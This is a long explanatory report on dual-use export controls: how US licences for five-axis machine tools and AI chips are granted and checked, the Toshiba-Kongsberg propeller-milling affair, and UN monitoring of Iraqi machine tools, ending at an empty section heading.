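# Machine Tool Export Enforcement and the Monitoring of AI Chips After Sale

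## What export licences require and how they are checked

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad for a stated purpose. Governments require licences for weapons, and also for dual-use items: products with both civilian and military uses. Precision machine tools have been on the control lists since the Cold War. Advanced computer chips are a newer addition. As GAO's *Export Controls* (2024) records, the US Commerce Department issued rules in 2022 and 2023 to keep advanced chips, and the equipment that makes them, out of foreign military use. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.)

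A dual-use item keeps its military value after the sale. A milling machine sold to cut airliner parts can cut missile parts ten years later in the same workshop. Governments would lose the trade if they refused every such sale, so they approve most of them and try to keep some control over the goods afterwards. In the United States, this is mainly the job of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses dual-use exports and enforces the controls on them.

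### Axes and accuracy

A machine tool is a powered machine that cuts or shapes metal. In the kinds that need a licence, a computer called a numerical controller steers the machine along several axes at once. An axis is one direction of movement. Three are straight lines (side to side, back and forth, up and down), and a five-axis machine adds two rotations, so the cutter can reach the metal from almost any angle while everything is moving. Watts, Bolton and Miller (2009) explain in *Critical Technology Assessment of Five Axis Simultaneous Control Machine Tools*, a study for BIS, that a five-axis machine can finish a complicated curved part in one go. With fewer axes, the operator has to stop and reposition the workpiece or carry it to another machine, and each of these steps can introduce errors.

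US licence applications have come from many industries. Aircraft, engine and medical firms have applied, but there have also been applications for machines to make moulds for shoe soles and to make equipment for the artificial insemination of cattle. Military uses include making quiet submarine propellers, turbine blades, gyroscope parts and components of nuclear weapons, according to a Defense Department list cited by Watts and colleagues.

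In 2009 export controls covered any milling machine with five simultaneous axes, whatever its accuracy. Watts and colleagues urged the government to add an accuracy limit, because firms in China and Taiwan already built comparable machines. The current control list, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), sets a limit based on "unidirectional positioning repeatability", which is how closely a machine returns to the same spot when it approaches from the same side. A five-axis mill is controlled if it repeats to within 0.9 micrometres on an axis shorter than a metre. The limit is 1.4 micrometres for axes of one to four metres and 6.0 for longer ones. A human hair is about 70 micrometres thick. Lathes need only two coordinated axes to qualify, with limits of 0.9 or 1.1 micrometres depending on length.

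Several details of the entry matter to anyone who has to check a machine later. The entry covers a machine without a numerical controller if the maker's specifications allow the buyer to fit one. It excludes several special-purpose machines, such as those that can make only crankshafts or dental prostheses. The accuracy figure can be for a model rather than an individual machine, in which case the builder measures five machines of that model and averages the results. If the model falls just outside the limit, the builder must reaffirm the figure every eighteen months.

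### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

A national control list achieves little if another country sells the same machine. During the Cold War, the Western states and Japan therefore restricted sales to the communist bloc together, through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). It kept three common lists, which The IT Law Wiki names as the industrial, munitions and atomic energy lists. According to *Digitizing Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a member needed its allies' permission to export a sensitive item. Enforcement was fairly simple because the goods were mostly physical and customs officers could stop them at the port of departure.

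According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's own history, CoCom's 17 members agreed in November 1993 to wind it up, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. They kept applying its lists nationally while they negotiated a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which held its first plenary meeting in April 1996 and settled its founding document that July with 33 members, including Russia. CoCom's atomic energy list went to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and a narrower dual-use list replaced its industrial one, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement*.

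Wassenaar is a much looser arrangement. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) describes a voluntary regime of 42 states that report to one another, twice a year, on what they have sold to non-members and what they have refused to sell. Each government decides for itself whether to grant a licence and on what terms. The results differ. When Watts and colleagues compared practice, Swiss machine tool firms typically waited two to four weeks for a licence, while US firms selling five-axis machines to China waited about three and a half months. Some European makers even advertised at trade shows that their customers could avoid American delays and conditions. (Much of this came from exporters, who had an interest in complaining, but the US waiting times come from BIS's own records.)

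After the Soviet bloc disappeared, regulators lost the simplest test of a sale, its destination. According to CSIS, the US system has since relied mostly on judging the individual buyer and on licences that permit specified activities by specified users.

### One licence, from application to delivery

Suppose a US firm wants to sell a five-axis mill to a maker of engine parts in a country for which the control list requires a licence. The firm first works out which entry on the list describes its machine. If it is unsure, it can ask BIS, which has 14 days to answer. It then submits an application which, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2004), names the importer who will take delivery, the end user (the party that will operate the machine) and the end use (what the machine will be used for). The importer and end user can be different companies. In GAO's example, an Indian firm imports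 thermal cameras and sells them to other Indian firms.

*Part 750* of the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) regulations sets the timetable for processing licence applications. Within nine days of registering an application, BIS must approve it, give notice that it intends to refuse it, return it, or refer it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. A five-axis mill is on the control list because of national security, which is Defense's main concern, and nuclear proliferation, which is Energy's. The departments have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial, and the rules treat a failure to reply as consent. If they disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee. A department that objects to the outcome can appeal to a higher committee, then to a board under the Commerce Secretary, and finally to the President. The whole process, including appeals,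 must finish within 90 days.

A licence decision can take longer than the official time limit because the clock stops while BIS waits for the applicant's answers or for assurances from a foreign government. It can also stop for a pre-licence check, in which officials try to confirm that the buyer exists and is reliable. If the buyer or its government blocks the check, BIS takes that into account. Watts and colleagues found that applications for five-axis machines took an average of 70 calendar days between 2001 and 2007. More recently, CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* cites exporters who say that reviews of technology exports are getting longer and that it is harder to find out where an application stands.

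BIS rarely denied licences for these machines. Of 217 applications in those seven years, it approved 184, returned 30 without a decision and denied three. Officials with doubts about a sale can instead approve it with licence conditions that the exporter or the buyer must follow. In 2004 the Commerce Department had 54 standard conditions, including bans on military end use and on connecting the item to a wide-area network without permission. It could also write new ones. A licence for chip-making equipment might limit how fine the circuits could be. According to officials who spoke to CSIS, some machine tool licences restricted what the machine could make and required the end user to print out records of its work for BIS.

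These conditions are a compromise between departments, which sometimes disagree about what they agreed to. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) reports that Defense officials pointed to seven licences from which BIS had removed agreed conditions without consulting them. BIS acknowledged doing so in five cases. It said the conditions either repeated promises the exporter had already made or covered items and uses that were not part of the sale.

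A BIS licence covers only the items, parties and end uses in the application, up to a fixed quantity and value, and is generally valid for four years. The exporter must pass the conditions on in writing to whoever has to obey them. A false statement in the application makes the licence void from the day of issue. BIS can also revoke any licence without notice, or order a shipment back while at sea.

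Exporters do not always ship the machines they have licences for. Watts and colleagues found that exporters had used only 23 percent of the five-axis licences issued from 2004 to 2007. The rest often went unused because the customer had cancelled or bought elsewhere, and one company held most of them. Licence files are therefore a poor guide to how many machines are abroad, and counting those machines also requires shipping records.

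The last step may be a visit. BIS calls any official check on a foreign buyer an end-use check, and one made after delivery a post-shipment verification. The guidelines that GAO described in 2004 required officials to visit the site, inspect the goods or the records of what became of them, and establish whether the whole shipment was there and in use as the licence stated. Officials also had to note signs of impropriety and evasive answers. Most buyers never receive such a visit. In 2023 BIS processed 37,943 licence applications and made 1,509 end-use checks, including those before and after shipment. Auditors have also found that visiting officials often did not check the licence conditions.

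### Diversion and the five questions

All these procedures are meant to prevent diversion, which means sending an exported item to a place or user, or putting it to a use, that its licence or the law does not allow. A buyer can divert a machine without moving it, by putting it to a prohibited use, and customs records would not show the change.

Any attempt to monitor an item after sale, whether by a visiting official or by a device inside the product, can try to answer five questions:

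1. **Does the item match its papers?** An inspector may find a machine of the right type whose serial number is not the one the manufacturer supplied. The licensed machine could then be anywhere.
2. **Where is it?** US officials in India once went to see a computer and learned that the company had sent it to its office in another city. That may be innocent, but they could not inspect it.
3. **Who holds it?** Importers resell, companies change owners, and the name on the licence may belong to a middleman.
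4. **What does the holder do with it?** This usually takes expertise. CSIS gives the example of wing spars: an engineer who stands in front of one can tell whether it is for a civilian or a military aircraft, and would find that harder from a stream of machine data.
5. **What follows if an answer is bad?** BIS can send a warning letter, refuse later licences, prosecute, or put the buyer on its Entity List, which restricts access to US exports. Some products can also shut down by themselves.

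Answering one question may not help answer the next. A tracking tag on a milling machine shows where the machine is, provided the tag is still attached, but not what the machine is cutting. A log of the cutting work shows what was cut, but not where, unless something ties the log to the right machine. The fifth question differs from the others because it depends on what a government or a manufacturer is willing to do, and better measurement does not make them more willing to act.

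### AI chips and total processing performance

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models. The best known are the data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) from the US company Nvidia. Developers produce a model through a training run, a computation that often lasts weeks and uses thousands of chips. Most of this computation consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, over and over, an enormous number of times.

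US regulators built their measure of a chip's speed on that step. Total processing performance, or TPP, is

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

with the results added up over all the processing units on the chip. The 2 is there because manufacturers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so a speed from a datasheet already includes it. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip multiplies. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and without this factor a maker's choice of format would change the score. The control list gives the example of a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and another that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Both come to 4,800.

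Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 989 by the bit length, 16, gives a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 15,800. Datasheets often list a higher speed for "sparse" calculations, which skip zeros, but that speed isn't used to calculate TPP under the rule.

A data-centre chip falls into the strictest category if its TPP is at least 4,800. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. A slower chip also qualifies if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres is at least 5.92. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres scores 6.7, so it qualifies. Without this second test, a buyer could make up for the limit by ordering more small chips.

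The rules on which buyers need a licence, and on what terms, have been less stable than the arithmetic. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Commerce revised them in January 2025 through the AI Diffusion Rule, then announced in May that it planned to rescind and replace that rule. A later rule (Federal Register, 2026) introduced case-by-case review for some chips below set performance limits. Applicants must certify, among other things, that the export will not delay orders from US customers.

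### The two goods compared

The machine tool figures in the table, except for useful life, come from Watts and colleagues and describe 2005 to 2008. The useful life figure for machine tools and the whole chip column are rough orders of magnitude.

| | Five-axis machine tool | AI chip such as the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | From machines for small engine parts to mills with slides many metres long | A module that one person can carry, often one of eight in a server |
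| Price | About $330,000; about $1 million for a custom machine | Tens of thousands of dollars |
| Units sold per year | About 170 US exports (515 in 2005–2007) | Millions worldwide |
| Useful life | Often decades | Around five years, sometimes longer |
| Dependence on the maker's service | High: 56% of buyers put service and support among their top five considerations | Mostly software and updates; few visits |
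| Network connection | Many controllers go online for diagnostics and data transfer | Fast links to other chips in the data centre; usually an internet connection too |
| Use from afar | The maker can read data remotely, but the metal has to be at the machine | Yes, over a network |

Machine tools and AI chips differ most sharply in number. Only 12 of those 515 machines went to China, few enough for one official to keep track of each one. A US maker took 15 weeks to build a standard model and 44 to build a custom one, so a buyer who lost a machine could not replace it quickly. Chips are mass-produced, and a suitcase can hold several.

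Machine tools have no real counterpart to remote access, in which a customer uses chips over a network without possessing them. A company can rent H100s in another country, train a model on them and download it, while the chips stay at the licensed location. An inspector could confirm that the right chips are in the right building and belong to the right owner, and still not know whose model they are training.

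## Toshiba and Kongsberg: propeller milling machines sold to the Soviet Union

In 1983 and 1984 the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine shipped eight large milling machines to Leningrad for cutting ship propellers. CoCom's rules forbade the sale, but Toshiba Machine got export licences by describing the machines as simpler ones. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, got licences the same way for the numerical controllers used in four of the machines. The Pentagon later blamed the machines for a generation of Soviet submarines that the US Navy had trouble hearing, though the evidence for that claim is much weaker than the evidence for the fraud.

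### The contracts and the false papers

*Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988) dates the first approach to autumn 1979, when the Soviet import agency Tekmashimport asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with a Moscow office, to find a maker of numerically controlled milling machines. Wako Koeki's Moscow representative, Hitori Kumagai, was responsible for contacting suppliers, and the company chose Toshiba Machine, in which the electronics group Toshiba Corporation held just over half the shares. Wicken, a researcher at the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, worked mainly from press reports and published documents.

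Toshiba Machine had refused a similar order in the mid-1970s. The company then saw a French competitor, Ratier-Forest, apparently take the business, according to Time's summary of an investigation by lawyers working for Toshiba Corporation. When the Soviets came back, Toshiba Machine's president told its export manager to win the order by any means.

The model they agreed on, the MBP-110, stood two storeys high, weighed at least 100 tonnes and could shape a propeller up to 11 metres across. It moved along nine axes at once. Tekmashimport insisted on Kongsberg controllers. Nobody has explained why, though Kongsberg had recently won a large order from a Soviet factory at Volgodonsk. Wako Koeki was already under scrutiny in Japan for trading with Vietnam, so C. Itoh took over the dealings with Moscow. C. Itoh was one of Japan's largest trading houses and Toshiba Machine's usual export agent.

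The parties signed in 1981. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, counts five contracts:

- C. Itoh sold Tekmashimport four milling machines, with spare parts and service for five years.
- Kongsberg's trading arm sold Tekmashimport a controller, also with a service agreement.
- Kongsberg's trading arm agreed to supply Toshiba Machine with controllers to fit before shipment.
- Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg, in a contract each, promised Wako Koeki a finder's fee.

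The four machines cost $17.4 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Wicken puts Kongsberg's share at about $2 million.

Western firms needed special permission to sell the Soviet bloc controllers that steered more than two axes at a time. Toshiba Machine therefore told Japan's trade ministry, MITI, that it was exporting a two-axis model called the TDP 70/110 to improve the electric power supply in Leningrad. In Norway, Kongsberg's sales manager for the region, a Briton named Bernard John Green, applied to export the NC 2000, a controller that Kongsberg had developed for Eastern customers. The application described a two-axis version, but Kongsberg delivered one that steered nine axes.

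Both ministries approved the exports from documents. Wicken writes that neither country's customs service could check what was in the crates, so control depended on the documents and on the firms policing themselves. Even for routine sales, Kongsberg's documents did not state how many axes a particular unit could steer. They referred to a product list that the firm had sent the ministry in 1977, which showed the NC 2000 as free of the embargo.

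Toshiba Machine did more to hide the sale. When Soviet visitors came to its plant, engineers showed them the simple functions during working hours and the rest after everyone else had gone home. The company also spread the income from one shipment over two half-year accounting periods to make the jump in sales less noticeable. Japanese newspapers cited by Wrubel later reported that MITI staff had written a memo explaining how to get around the CoCom rules. These reports do not show that anyone at the ministry knew what was really going to Leningrad.

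The same method worked again in April 1983, when Toshiba Machine sold four smaller five-axis machines for $10.7 million and declared them as drilling machines. Kongsberg was not involved.

Financial pressure explains much of Kongsberg's behaviour. Its Data Division, which made the controllers, had rarely made a profit and was threatened with closure. Green said that Kongsberg would never have won the Toshiba order if it had followed the rules. Wicken adds that many European engineers saw CoCom as a way to protect American exporters, and that under Norwegian law breaking CoCom's rules was not itself a crime, though lying to the ministry was.

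### Engineers in Leningrad

The machines went to the Baltic shipyard. Two of the nine-axis machines were in place by December 1983, and the others followed. All four five-axis machines were running by late 1984. Engineers from Japan and Norway made six trips in eighteen months to install the nine-axis machines, according to Wrubel, and Soviet engineers went to Japan four times to check on their order.

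According to The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold*, Toshiba's lawyers found that the two firms had altered the nine-axis machines to a lower specification before shipment and that Kongsberg employees restored the full capability in Leningrad. Even a careful inspection at a Japanese port might have missed the fraud, but a visit to the yard a year later would have found machines with seven more axes than their licences stated.

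Kongsberg staff also trained the operators and ran the systems in. Under a five-year service agreement, both suppliers could expect to stay in contact with the yard. They knew where the machines were, who was operating them and roughly what for. Some Toshiba Machine employees had seen a "very twisted propeller", of the kind that suits a quiet submarine, on a machine made by the French firm Forest Line, the successor to Ratier-Forest. The employees later cited this as an excuse, saying that other countries were breaking the rules too.

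There is no sign that either government asked the engineers what they had seen. No account of the affair records a visit to the shipyard by a Western official, before or after the scandal. CoCom's safeguards consisted of paperwork. An importing government certified that the goods would arrive and that nobody would re-export them without its approval, and CoCom's "end-user" check consisted of a declaration from the buyer. For controllers shipped from Norway to Japan, the import certificate transferred responsibility to the Japanese authorities. Once the machines had left Japan, only the Soviet government could inspect them. King's College London notes that the location of the nine-axis machines was later disputed.

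### Two accounts of the discovery

By one account, an insider named Kumagai exposed the sale. After losing his job at Wako Koeki, he described it in a December 1985 letter to CoCom in Paris. Japanese officials claimed he had first threatened to talk unless someone paid him. Kumagai said he had acted to protect the security of Japan and the free world, according to the headline of an article indexed under the Congressional Record's *Toshiba Corp* (1987) entry.

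In the other account, American intelligence discovered the sales. Pentagon officials maintained that a series of clues, rather than a letter, had led them to the two firms. According to King's College London, the Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and combined this with other evidence.

The letter account has much better support than the intelligence account. CoCom told Japan about the letter that same December, and MITI opened an inquiry early in 1986. Toshiba's lawyers also traced the inquiry to a statement by a former trading-company employee, and Kumagai later published a confession. The intelligence account rests on what officials told reporters, and the sound of a propeller does not reveal which firm's machine cut it. Both accounts may be partly true. If the US Navy was already worried about quieter submarines, that would help explain why the Pentagon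 pursued the allegation when others were ready to drop it.

MITI's first inquiry relied on the company's own answers. Toshiba Machine's executives all gave the same false account while employees burned documents in the factory furnaces, and MITI closed the case. In December 1986 two senior Pentagon officials flew to Tokyo to press for another inquiry. A month later the Americans told Norway's CoCom delegation about Kongsberg. The Norwegian trade ministry reviewed the firm's licence applications, but these were false and showed no sign of a violation.

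*The Washington Times* first reported the sales in March 1987. MITI questioned Toshiba Machine again and received more untrue statements, this time stamped with the company president's seal. On 30 April Japanese police raided 14 offices and homes and took away two roomfuls of evidence, according to a chronology in the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987). The raids led to the admissions that MITI had failed to obtain. Norwegian police, who had begun investigating in March, confirmed the American allegations at about the same time.

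### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quiet?

A submarine's propeller makes noise in two main ways. One is cavitation, which happens when the blades turn so fast that the pressure beside them drops and the water turns to vapour, forming bubbles that make noise as they collapse. The other is a regular tone that the blades produce as they cut through the disturbed water behind the hull. Swept-back, or skewed, blades work better in that water and can turn more slowly, but their surfaces curve in several directions at once. A machine with many axes can cut these surfaces from a rough casting with far less handwork.

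In the summer of 1987, American politicians claimed that the sale had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth of its former level. Articles such as The National Interest's *Russia's Akula-Class Submarines Were Stealth Sharks (Thanks to Japan)* still repeat a popular version of the claim, which links the machines to the Akula, an attack submarine launched in 1985.

The dates fit this claim poorly, because several quieter classes were at sea or under construction before the yard had any of Toshiba's machines. The CIA's *Soviet Submarine Construction Program During 1982* lists the Victor III among the submarines that Soviet yards were then building. Some in the US Navy considered that class as quiet as the American Sturgeon class, according to The National Interest's *Victor III*. The CIA report also records the 1982 launches of the second Typhoon and the second Oscar, and Norway's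 chief of defence counted both classes among the quieter new types. Cote's *The Third Battle*, a history of the US Navy's contest with Soviet submarines, dates the period of "acoustic parity" from 1980.

The machines may still have helped make some Soviet submarines quieter. The Sierra class appeared in 1984 and the Akula class a year later, so both could have had propellers made on the new machines. The yard could also have made replacement propellers for older boats. But the designers must have settled most of what made the new classes quiet before the first machine was running.

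Soviet yards had also been buying Western machines for this work for years. Norwegian police examined 141 Kongsberg controllers that had gone to the Soviet Union since 1974, mostly fitted to other firms' machines. They concluded that 112 of the sales had broken CoCom's rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reported that the police named suppliers in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain as well as Toshiba Machine, and that all the governments concerned except West Germany's had ignored Norway's requests for help. (The suppliers were under suspicion; the police report did not convict them of anything.)

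The total of 112 controllers overstates the technology transfer. Wicken points out that 32 of them dated from before CoCom's members had agreed whether the rules covered that type. Another 55 controlled three axes, and governments commonly allowed such exports if the exporter asked, but Kongsberg had not asked. He also sets aside an order of four-axis controllers, because witnesses told the police that these went onto a machine with only three axes. He counts 17 controllers as serious cases: three programmable controllers for Volgodonsk, ten five-axis units for French machines, and the four nine-axis units for Toshiba's machines.

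Some of the earliest sales matter more than these to the submarine question. Between 1974 and 1976, Kongsberg supplied controllers to yards including one in Kiev and the same Baltic shipyard in Leningrad. Most of the controllers ran French five-axis machines for cutting ship propellers, turbine blades and propeller models. So the Soviet Union could mill propellers on five axes several years before it bought anything from Toshiba.

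The giant nine-axis machines may have had little to do with submarines. Wrubel reports that by June 1987 American officials believed the yard used the five-axis machines for submarine propellers and the nine-axis machines for aircraft carriers. If they were right, Kongsberg's share of the Toshiba deal contributed little to the submarine fleet, although its controllers on French machines may have contributed more.

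A submarine's noise comes from its hull moving through the water, its engines and its reactor pumps, as well as its propeller. Wicken infers from the Norwegian chief of defence's 1985 study that Western listening equipment mainly picked up the machinery. Vice Admiral Bruce DeMars, who was responsible for submarine warfare in the US Navy, called the recent Soviet gains "more evolutionary than revolutionary". Researchers at Norway's defence research establishment estimated that many small changes had been halving the noise every three years. At that rate, the noise would fall twentyfold in about 13 years without a sudden breakthrough.

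Espionage was a competing explanation for the quieter Soviet submarines. The American sailor John Walker and his spy ring had sold the Soviet Union naval secrets for 17 years, including information about how the US Navy tracked submarines. Navy Secretary John Lehman held the ring responsible "in no small measure" for what the Soviets had learned about building quiet submarines.

The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that the machines mattered because they let the yard make quiet propellers in greater numbers. The Norwegian government and the head of its defence research establishment reached this conclusion. Norwegian experts, apparently in agreement with their American colleagues, thought that Soviet workers could already make good quiet propellers by finishing the castings by hand, as American yards still did for much of the work. But this was slow, and the Soviet navy had about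 300 submarines. Melvyn Paisley, an assistant secretary of the US Navy, likewise named production technology as one of two areas in which the Soviets had gained from Western know-how. Some naval writers still consider the loss serious. The Naval Submarine League's review of Cote's book, *Innovation in the U.S. Navy's Silent Cold War Struggle with Soviet Submarine*, calls the Toshiba sale and the Walker ring "major blows".

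The public record does not show how many propellers the yard made on these machines or for which boats, so the damage estimates are hard to trust. The Pentagon gave a figure of at least $1 billion. Wrubel cites one estimate of more than $10 billion and another, from a Pentagon official, of $25 to $30 billion over fifteen to twenty years. King's College London gives a range of $1 billion to $100 billion. These figures mostly describe what the United States might spend to regain its lead in detecting submarines, so they depend on how much of the lost lead one attributes to the sale. The US Navy was already spending heavily for the same purpose. By Wicken's figures, it spent or budgeted $15 billion on new detection systems between 1983 and 1987.

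The people estimating the damage also had an interest in the result. The Pentagon's export-control officials were fighting a bill in the House of Representatives that would have loosened controls on sales to allies, and Wicken argues that they publicised the case to help defeat the bill. Norway, which was trying to avoid sanctions, had reason to play down the damage.

### Penalties and new rules

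The Japanese and Norwegian governments were the first to act against the firms. Most of the measures in this table come from the Office of Management and Budget papers.

| Firm | Consequences at home |
|---|---|
| Toshiba Machine | A one-year ban on all trade with 14 Soviet-bloc countries, including service and spare parts; resignation of the president; arrest of two senior officials |
| Toshiba Corporation | Resignation of the chairman and the president; no finding that the parent company knew |
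| C. Itoh | A three-month ban on exporting machine tools to the bloc |
| Wako Koeki | A letter of warning |
| Kongsberg | Closure of the trading company; an end to all business with the Warsaw Pact; a new chief executive; criminal charges against three officials |

King's College London estimates that the trade ban cost Toshiba Machine more than $100 million. The criminal penalties were light. In March 1988 a Tokyo court fined the company two million yen and gave the two officials suspended sentences. Norway's two-year time limit for prosecuting export violations ran out in June 1987, at the height of the affair. Police could still charge people with giving the trade ministry false information. They also found that ministry officials had destroyed many of the documents on the sales.

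Congress wanted harsher penalties. House members smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn, and the Senate voted 92 to 5 for an amendment by Senator Jake Garn to ban imports from the Toshiba and Kongsberg groups for two to five years. The Reagan administration opposed compulsory sanctions, arguing that they would invite retaliation and make allies less willing to cooperate on export controls. Large American companies also lobbied against the ban because they depended on Toshiba for parts. Apple, for instance, had no other supplier for one of its printers.

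Congress passed narrower sanctions in the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988. The law barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years. It also stopped federal agencies from buying from them or their parent companies, with exceptions. Before the law passed, the government had already suspended a $100 million Air Force contract for Toshiba portable computers, according to Tech Monitor, and revoked Kongsberg's automatic licence to buy American high technology.

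Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for export violations from three years to five and the maximum trade ban from one year to three. It also promised to increase its export-control inspectors from 34 to 80, which most observers still thought too few, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Toshiba Corporation began requiring its subsidiaries, which numbered at least 300, to get its approval before selling strategic goods. The Los Angeles Times' *Weinberger Ends Pacific Tour, Cites Japan's Assurances on Safeguarding Technology* reported that US Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone agreed in Tokyo to strengthen their countries' anti-submarine capabilities.

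Norway had six officials overseeing its export licences, while the US Commerce Department's licensing office had 488. The Norwegian government announced that it would add licensing staff and customs experts and make random checks of companies' internal procedures. Its new export law, which parliament passed that December, made violations a crime in their own right. The government's proposal for the law extended the time limit for prosecution to ten years and covered services and technology as well as goods. CoCom members agreed at a special meeting in July 1987 to pay more attention to licensing and enforcement.

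As part of the penalties, Japan forbade Toshiba Machine to service its machines in the Soviet bloc, and Kongsberg stopped all software and hardware support for equipment it had already delivered. Both measures made the shipyard's work harder, but they also ended visits by the suppliers' engineers, the only Westerners known to have seen the machines in operation. Under their reforms, Japan and Norway hired people to examine applications, companies and shipments, but neither country arranged for anyone to inspect machines after delivery.

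## Iraq: machine tools under continuous United Nations monitoring, 1991 to 1998

From 1994 to 1998, inspectors based in Baghdad checked where Iraq's precision machine tools were and what they were used to make. The UN Security Council had required this monitoring after the 1991 Gulf War, and two bodies shared the work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) covered equipment that could help make nuclear weapons. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Council had created for Iraq, covered missiles and chemical and biological weapons. The two bodies often inspected the same workshops because a precise lathe can serve either a nuclear or a missile programme.

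### Matrix Churchill

Iraq bought many of its machine tools from Western firms in the 1980s. One supplier was Matrix Churchill, a firm in Coventry, England, that the Iraqi government had bought. The firm got its export licences by stating a civilian end use, but one of its contracts was for machines to make shell fuses and another was for machines to make rocket launcher parts.

British officials had early warnings. In 1987, military advisers worried that Iraq could make munitions on the computer-controlled lathes it was buying, according to The Independent's *Military advisers' warnings on exports to Iraq ignored*. The newspaper also reported that on 30 November 1987 the trade department received an intelligence report on Iraq's plans to make its own munitions, and that the government approved licences for Matrix Churchill two days later. It also reported that a defence official's note,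 disclosed at a public inquiry, recorded that Margaret Thatcher, then prime minister, had agreed not to revoke licences.

From August 1988, junior ministers applied the export guidelines more liberally without telling Parliament or Customs, according to MEED's *How the UK backed Saddam*. Customs later prosecuted the Matrix Churchill case. The trial collapsed after one of the ministers, Alan Clark, admitted he had known the machines could make shells, according to Oxford University Press' *The Scott Report*. Sir Richard Scott, the judge who led the inquiry, found that some ministers had not seen the intelligence. He concluded that one of them, William Waldegrave, would not have allowed the licences if he had known its contents.

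Iraq had Swiss machine tools as well as British ones. UN inspectors found 11 machines from the Swiss firm Agie at five Iraqi nuclear and missile sites in 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Outfitting China's Military--Again*.

### The mandate

Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire in April 1991, banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. Inspectors destroyed some machine tools that Iraq had used to build banned missiles. Iraq kept others for civilian industry and for the shorter-range missiles it was still allowed to build.

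On 11 October 1991 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 715, which approved plans for monitoring Iraq's machine tools. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes its decisions binding. The monitoring had no end date. Inspectors could go to any site immediately and copy any record there.

Iraq called the plans unlawful, according to a United Nations chronology, and did not accept them until November 1993. It had a strong reason to give in, because the Council would not lift its ban on Iraqi exports, including oil, until Iraq met its disarmament obligations.

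### Lists, tags and notices

*Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (Türk and van Walsum, 1999) asked the Security Council to circulate an UNSCOM report on how the monitoring system worked. The system started with an inventory, for which Iraq had to declare every six months the equipment that met the technical descriptions in the plans and the sites that held it. The missile declarations alone came to about 1,000 pages each time.

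Iraq's early lists led to disputes. In March 1993 IAEA inspectors went to the Hatteen works to follow up on some explosives and found 242 machine tools in the workshops, according to the IAEA's *The Implementation of Security Council Resolutions 687, 707 and 715* (1993). Iraq had declared none of the computer-controlled lathes among them, arguing that they did not meet the specifications. The IAEA sent machine tool experts, who examined 148 disputed machines at Hatteen and elsewhere and agreed with Iraq about 144 of them. They withheld judgement on the other four until someone could measure their accuracy. The IAEA still reminded Iraq that only the agency could decide which machines counted.

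The inspectors also used suppliers' records to find machines. In June 1993 the IAEA used outside information about deliveries to Iraq to pick out a munitions factory, and found 50 machines there that matched the records.

Inspectors fixed tamper-proof tags to important machines to identify them on later visits, and put seals on others. After a cruise missile attack on the Al Rabiya factory in January 1993, an IAEA team had to return to check the sealed machines there.

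Iraq also had to notify the inspectors before it moved monitored equipment. *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (IAEA, 1998) reports that, in the year to August 1998, Iraq made 51 requests to release or move equipment or to change the use of a building. The IAEA approved 46, refused two and asked for more information about the other three. It kept monitoring the items after it approved a move.

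In 1996 the Council adopted Resolution 1051, which added a system for reporting Iraq's imports. By August 1998 inspectors had received about 100 notices of planned sales, seven involving items on the IAEA's list. If inspectors found an unreported item in Iraq and got no adequate explanation, they could destroy it. But UNSCOM admitted that it could not count on detecting an import that Iraq kept in storage or used at an unlisted site.

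The table shows the scale of the work. The missile figures come from UNSCOM. The IAEA figures come from the agency's 1998 report and its 1995 publication, *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions 687, 707 and 715*.

| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Sites in UNSCOM's monitoring database, all weapon types | More than 300 |
| Sites on the missile list | About 80 |
| Cameras at missile sites | 74, at 15 facilities |
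| Tagged dual-use items in the missile area | 38 |
| Inspections by resident missile teams | About 350 a year |
| IAEA inspections, October 1994 to April 1995 | More than 160, at about 70 facilities |
| IAEA inspections, September 1997 to August 1998 | 473, at about 180 locations |

The 38 tagged items were a small fraction of Iraq's machine tools, since Hatteen alone had 242. For most other dual-use equipment, UNSCOM relied on continually updated inventories and visits.

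### Judging a machine by its work

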